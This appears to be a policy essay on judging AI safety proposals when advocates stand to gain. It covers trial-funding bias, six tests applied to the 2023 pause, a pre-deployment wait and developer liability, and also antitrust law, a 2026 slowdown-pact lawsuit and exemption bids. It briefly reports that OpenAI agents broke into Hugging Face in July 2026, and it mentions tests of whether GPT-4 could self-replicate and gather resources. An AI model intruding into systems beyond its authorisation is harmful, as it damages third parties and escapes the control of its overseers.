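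The physicians recognised good methods and were more willing to prescribe drugs that had done well in rigorous trials. They also rated trials lower if a drug company had funded them. The odds that a physician rated a company-funded trial as highly rigorous were 37% lower than for a trial with no funding statement. The odds of having confidence in the results were 29% lower, and the odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were 32% lower. If half of physicians would otherwise have been willing to prescribe it, that reduction would leave about 40% willing. The difference was larger when the comparison was with NIH-funded trials.

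For comparison, MDedge reports that physicians were 36% less willing to prescribe a drug when its trial had low rather than medium rigour. Learning that a drug company had paid for the trial therefore mattered to them almost as much as a noticeable design flaw.

Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that physicians had downgraded industry-funded research "similarly for high-quality studies and low-quality studies". This looks like a mistake, because random assignment and blinding leave a sponsor less room to influence the result. Jeffrey Drazen, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, argued that physicians should judge a trial by its design and not its sponsor, according to BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012). David Gorski, the surgeon who wrote the Science-Based Medicine article, partly disagreed. A company can selectively report the results of even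 a well-designed trial. He thought most of the physicians were about right, or perhaps a little too sceptical.

It is also unclear whether the physicians knew that the experiment was about disclosure of funding. Their invitation described a study of how physicians make prescribing decisions, but NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) reports that they did know. If so, some may have paid more attention to funding than they would at work.

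Two later experiments did not find the same effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a 2014 trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that such disclosures greatly affected their confidence in a trial's conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a 2019 study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding did not change how reliable or relevant they thought a trial was, even though many were critical of the industry. They were more critical of trials with positive results, whoever had paid for them. Psychiatrists with more scientific experience found the trial less credible, while those who saw drug-company representatives or received drug-company funding found it more credible.

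One possible explanation is that the American physicians saw all three funding statements side by side, which made the company's money stand out. That would fit the finding that people discount conflicted advice more when they can compare it with advice from an unbiased source. But the studies also differed in country, specialty and year, so it's hard to be sure.

### How large the discount should be

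It is reasonable to discount industry-funded trials somewhat, since several studies have found that they report positive conclusions more often than other trials do. How much to discount them depends on how often a company would report success for a drug that doesn't work.

Suppose half of new drugs work, and trials of those drugs report success 90% of the time. If weakly designed trials by independent researchers report success for 10% of useless drugs, a physician who reads of a success should be 90% confident that the drug works. If a company's weak trials report success for 30% of useless drugs, the physician should be only 75% confident. Rigorous trials might report success for 5% of useless drugs when independent researchers run them and 8% when companies do, which would justify confidence of 95% and 92%. In this example, company funding should lower the physician's confidence by 15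 percentage points when the trial is weak and by 3 when it is rigorous.

Selective reporting, which worries Gorski, can reverse that conclusion. Suppose the company runs five rigorous trials, each with a 5% chance of a false success, and publishes only the best. A useless drug then has a 23% chance of at least one success, and the physician should be only about 82% confident that the drug works. Even a careful reader can't learn from a funding disclosure how many other trials the company ran, so they can't tell whether to lower their confidence by 3 percentage points or 13.

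Policymakers face the same difficulty when a company publishes a test showing that a rival's model is dangerous, although AI legislation is very different from coins, dice and invented drugs, and policymakers have staff who can investigate a claim. If they know that the company would gain from a rule, they have reason to be careful. To judge how careful to be, they would also have to find out how many tests the company ran and how often such tests give false alarms.

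## Testing a safety proposal on its merits

A rule's benefits and harms don't depend on who proposed it. In the two-firm market example, the trailing firm gained the same amount whether the rule left society better or worse off. AT&T profited from the protective devices it made customers rent, but the company was right that badly designed equipment could be dangerous.

An advocate's motive is useful only as a clue to something else, such as whether they have left out evidence. Once a policymaker has all the evidence and can check it, the motive adds nothing. People with nothing to gain also misjudge risks and costs, so their proposals need checking too.

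### When motive still matters

A company's motive matters when its evidence is private. If it reports that internal tests found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, outsiders can't repeat the tests, so they have to consider what the company would gain from being believed. Outside evaluators could check such a report if they had the same access as employees, which Amodei and Altman have both promised, and if the company didn't choose which of their findings to publish.

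Who backs a rule also matters when they will help write or enforce its details. The straight whiskey makers backed a sound principle, honest labels, but a sympathetic official then turned it into a rule that made their competitors print "imitation" on the bottle. Similarly, a legislator who votes for the SAFE AI Act can't know which companies its limits on growth will bind, because a government agency would decide that later, probably with technical advice from the companies. Congress could reduce the danger by writing the most valuable details, such as the threshold, into the statute and by making the agency publish who proposed each change.

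A company's lobbying may also decide which risks get attention. Suppose a legislature has time for only one AI bill this year. One bill would benefit society by 10 and another by 30, and a company gets the first onto the agenda because it would slow a rival. That bill is worth passing on its merits, but society misses the extra 20 that the other would have brought. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three co-authors made a related objection to the 2023 pause letter, arguing that talk of hypothetical powerful systems distracted people from harms that AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers. To detect this problem, a policymaker has to compare a proposal with whatever it displaced, as well as with having no rule.

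Opponents' interests need the same scrutiny, and opponents often have more at stake. In the two-firm example, the leader had about six times as much to lose from the rule as its rival had to gain. Opponents also tend to know the most about what compliance would cost. Before Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1990, some in the industry forecast that cutting emissions would cost as much as $1,500 a ton. For most of the following decade, permits to emit a ton sold for less than $200. The forecasters may still have been honest, since railways had unexpectedly made it much cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal. But a regulator should ask to see the working behind a cost forecast, especially one from the companies that would pay.

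### Six tests

A policymaker can put the following questions to any safety proposal.

1. Is the risk supported by evidence from outside the advocate? An interested company may publish only the results that help it. People who would gain nothing from the rule, or would lose by it, have less reason to do so.
2. Who pays, and how much? A high cost to one company may be justified if it makes the public safer, but a cost that adds no safety benefits only that company's rivals. The estimate should include customers as well as companies, and lost time as well as money.
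3. Would the argument stand if the advocate were the one bound? Swapping the companies' names helps separate reasons about danger from reasons about a particular rival.
4. Would a more even rule give the same safety? If it would, the uneven part of the rule isn't protecting anyone.
5. Does the advocate accept the cost now? Paying voluntarily is harder to fake than a speech. Refusing to pay is weaker evidence, because a company that acts alone may lose its position without making anyone safer.
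6. Who can revise or end the rule? Companies change places, so a rule that is fair this year may later protect the company that asked for it.

The questions about evidence, cost and a more even rule concern the merits directly. The rest help find weak points in the argument or the design. The table applies all six to three proposals.

| Test | Six-month pause (2023) | Wait of 60 to 90 days | Liability for frontier developers |
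|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence of the risk | Some, mostly opinion | Yes | Less necessary, except for catastrophes |
| Who pays | Probably the leader, but unclear how much | Depends on the wording | Companies that cause harm and can afford to pay |
| Argument stands if the advocate is bound | Yes | Yes, but not for every wording | Yes, except for the limit to frontier developers |
| More even rule would be as safe | Yes, with a separate clock for each company | Yes, and probably safer | Yes, with compulsory insurance |
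| Advocate accepts the cost now | Inconclusive | Partly | Inconclusive |
| Who can revise or end it | Nobody named | A regulator | Courts and legislatures |

### The six-month pause

In March 2023 the evidence of danger came largely from people with no connection to Musk's company, but it was thin. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI's long-run effects would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Only about one in six of the invited researchers had replied, and opinions about the long run are weak evidence about the next model. In preliminary experiments before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center had found that early versions of the model couldn't copy themselves and gather resources on their own.

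It is harder to tell whom the pause would have slowed. The limit would have constrained OpenAI first, but Altman said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. If so, the pause might have slowed OpenAI very little. But the company could have been planning other models slightly more powerful than GPT-4, and outsiders had no way to check.

The signatories argued that nobody, including the developers, could reliably control ever more powerful systems. That argument would have been just as good if Musk's company had built GPT-4 and OpenAI had been the newcomer.

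Freezing every company at its current level would have made the pause more even, but it would have held back more development and might have added little safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader's capability creates danger, so stopping a follower that is well behind does not reduce the danger.

A better redesign would give each company its own six-month pause, starting when it first reaches GPT-4's level. Suppose a follower is eight months behind the leader and works at the same speed. The leader stops immediately and restarts in month 6. The follower reaches the limit in month 8, stops, and restarts in month 14, still eight months behind. Under the letter's version, the follower would never have had to stop, and the leader's advantage would have shrunk to two months. The frontier stands still for six months in both versions, so the safety benefit is about the same. The follower's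 product still gets closer to the leader's while the leader waits, but the follower loses that gain during its own pause.

Musk gave up nothing by signing. His signature would have been more informative if he had promised that X.AI would wait six months when it reached GPT-4's level, whatever its rivals did.

The proposal was weakest on how the pause would end. The signatories asked for "at least" six months, during which laboratories and independent experts would agree on shared safety protocols. They didn't say who would decide whether the protocols were good enough, so companies that were catching up could have argued for an extension whenever the pause was about to end. This was a good reason to reject that version of the pause, whether or not Musk signed it.

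### The wait of 60 to 90 days

Better evidence supports Amodei's proposal that a company wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, not Anthropic, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate an embarrassing failure. But the attack doesn't show that 60 days of testing would have revealed the problem in time. To choose between 14, 60 and 90 days, legislators would need to know how long evaluators have taken to find serious faults in earlier models.

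The wait delays a company by less than its full length, because research continues with the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a company that waits 60 days falls behind by 12 days of work at the old speed. That work takes 10 days with the new model, so the delay is 10 days. If the new model would make research 50% faster, the same wait causes a delay of 20 days.

The earlier model that the law uses for comparison determines whether the wait applies to every company or only to the leader. Even if the law compares each new model with the same company's previous one, a leader that improves in many small steps might never have to wait, while a trailing company that catches up in one jump would.

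Swapping names helps a policymaker choose between these versions. Amodei's basic argument, that AI systems shouldn't improve their successors without human involvement, applies equally to every company. But a company in second place could support a rule that makes only the leader wait, since the rule wouldn't slow it down. The policymaker should ask whether that company would still support the same wording after taking the lead.

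A more even-handed version of the rule would compare each model with the model its developer previously used for research, and would add up small improvements until they counted as a large one. It would apply to every company above a fixed level of capability. A company in second place would then have little to gain from the rule. This version would probably also be safer, because a trailing company's model may soon be as dangerous as the leader's was a few months earlier.

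Anthropic already bears part of the burden through its 14-day wait, and its reluctance to wait longer alone doesn't show whether it is sincere. A better test will come when Congress drafts the details. Accepting wording that is inconvenient for its next model would be better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than publishing another essay.

Under Amodei's outline, a regulator could lengthen the wait. A company with a model nearly ready would then lobby for a shorter wait, and its rivals for a longer one. Congress could require the regulator to publish its reasons and to apply any change only to models finished at least six months later. Companies then couldn't be sure whom the change would hurt. The regulator would need a separate power for emergencies, and the rule could expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

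### Liability for frontier developers

Legislators can adopt a liability rule without agreeing on how large the risk is, because a company pays damages only if its product causes harm. If the danger proves imaginary, the rule costs little beyond legal advice and insurance. This advantage is smaller for catastrophes that would cost more than a company is worth. Legislators would then probably have to require insurance, and someone would have to estimate the risk to set the premiums.

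Companies with equally safe products should expect to pay about the same for each use, although a company too small to pay for a disaster escapes most of the cost. Limiting the rule to frontier developers also favours companies just below the threshold, which would face only the ordinary law on negligence and defective products.

That limit is hard to defend if we imagine the rule binding its advocate too. An accident that does $1 billion of damage is equally bad whether the model is just above the threshold or just below it. If a trailing company believes that liability would make the leaders more careful, it should expect the same effect on itself. If its models are much less likely to cause such an accident, its expected bill would be small anyway.

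Legislators could remove most of this advantage by making every developer liable for severe harm. They could then require insurance only from companies whose models might cause a catastrophe. If that would bankrupt smaller developers, the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power offers a possible solution. Operators of large US reactors buy a fixed amount of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all of them contribute to a shared fund. But each operator has less reason to be careful when the others help pay for its accidents.

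Supporting a liability bill that may never pass costs a company much less than accepting liability now, so it is unclear whether the companies that support liability would accept its cost today. They could show that they would by publishing how much insurance they carry for harm to third parties, or by removing the limits on damages from their contracts with customers.

Courts would work out the details of liability over many cases, so no company could easily rewrite the rule at once. But companies that are often in court have an advantage, as the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974. They can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones that might set a helpful precedent. A large AI company could do this, but most injured people and start-ups could not.

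### Motive under US antitrust law

American companies may generally ask the government for a rule even if they want it only to hurt their rivals. Lawyers call this the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases.

The *Noerr* case, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1961, concerned railways that had hired a publicity firm to turn the public and state officials against long-distance truckers. The firm disguised some of its material as the work of independent groups, and the railways helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Court held that this campaign didn't violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, even if its only purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors. The justices reasoned that representative government depends on people telling it what they want, and that people often want laws that benefit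 themselves.

In the 1965 *Pennington* case, a small coal company alleged that the miners' union and large mining companies had jointly lobbied for a higher minimum wage on federal coal contracts to raise small mines' costs and drive them out of business. The Supreme Court held that the joint lobbying was lawful, but that the union could lose its protection from antitrust law if it had agreed with the large companies to impose a wage scale on other employers.

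The doctrine doesn't protect sham petitions, in which a company uses the process itself to harm a competitor and isn't seeking the result it asks for. For example, it might object to every licence its competitor applies for, regardless of merit, to cause delay. Under a 1993 decision about lawsuits, a court considers motive only if the case was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable person could have expected to win. Congress set a similar pair of conditions for petitions to the FDA. Viasat's complaint about Starlink probably wouldn't have counted as baseless, since the FCC took the collision risk seriously enough to attach conditions to SpaceX's licence.

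A good motive does much less to protect private agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that engineers who competed on price would design unsafe structures. The Court ruled that companies can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition is harmful, and that only Congress could make such an exception.

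Companies that write safety standards through a private body can also be liable. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential private fire-safety code. They said plastic gave off poisonous fumes when it burned. They recruited 230 new members to vote at the annual meeting of the association that published the code, and won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that Noerr-Pennington didn't protect them, even though many state and local governments routinely adopted the code as law. AI companies that agree on standards through an industry body could face the same liability.

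### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs want the court to stop the alleged agreement and award them three times their losses, as antitrust law allows.

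The plaintiffs accept much the same distinction as the Supreme Court drew in *Pennington*. They object to a private pact, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they also don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even warned that AI "could kill us all" if such companies control safety through private agreements.

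Most of their evidence is public. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, and its endorsement by Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind later that day as acceptance. They also allege that company representatives had met regularly since July. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

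Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from the government, and Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption. Stan reports that the plaintiffs use this exchange to argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Asking for a waiver is lawful, but the Court said in *Pennington* that a judge may admit evidence of lobbying if it helps show the purpose of other conduct.

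A company can agree with an essay without agreeing to slow down. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, antitrust plaintiffs have had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not just that competitors acted alike. The case looks weakest against SpaceXAI, because the main evidence is Musk's comment that "Dario is right", and Lehane didn't name the company as a partner. It is stronger against the other three, but only if their joint work included a commitment about speed. Sharing methods for testing models would be much easier to defend.

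Losses may also be hard to prove. The plaintiffs say that subscribers are paying the same price for less improvement than competition would have produced, but Levine notes that they admit in their complaint that no effect on products had yet appeared. Even a doubtful case might discourage companies from cooperating, because the damages claimed could be large. If an agreement made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less, each subscriber would lose $1 a month, or $12 a year, and could claim triple that, $36. Ten million subscribers could claim $360 million.

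By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded, and the court hadn't certified a class of subscribers. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December.

### Proposals for an antitrust exemption

An exemption could cover anything from conversations about safety to a joint slowdown. In September, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver. Companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" is the administration's charge that the companies want to protect themselves from competitors.

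Congress had considered the idea before Amodei's essay. Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they might use it to stifle competition.

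Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts that companies are sincere when they ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests can be consistent, because a law might take years to pass while an agreement could start within weeks. But suspicion is reasonable when an exemption would let the companies write the limits themselves, perhaps with trailing companies and newcomers excluded from the talks. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse, though they too want some structure for safety talks.

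Much useful cooperation doesn't require companies to slow down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. Of these, the pause most obviously restricts what companies produce. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from helpful cooperation, and suggests guidance from regulators or legislation modelled on existing frameworks for joint research. One existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, lets qualifying joint ventures that notify the government limit antitrust damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation in 2024, two years before Amodei called for a slowdown, so it didn't invent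 the request to support his call.

Other specialists doubt that companies need a new exemption. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that if regulators weighed safety against lost competition, they might contradict the 1978 engineering decision and invite companies to defend their agreements by citing many other social goals.

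Guidance probably wouldn't have prevented the September lawsuit, because a business review letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. To slow down together without that risk, companies would need protection from Congress or a law that limits all of them. A law limiting every company largely avoids the antitrust problem, since companies that obey it don't need an agreement with their rivals. Legislators would then decide who must slow down and for how long, and trailing companies, newcomers and the public could challenge the terms before they took effect.
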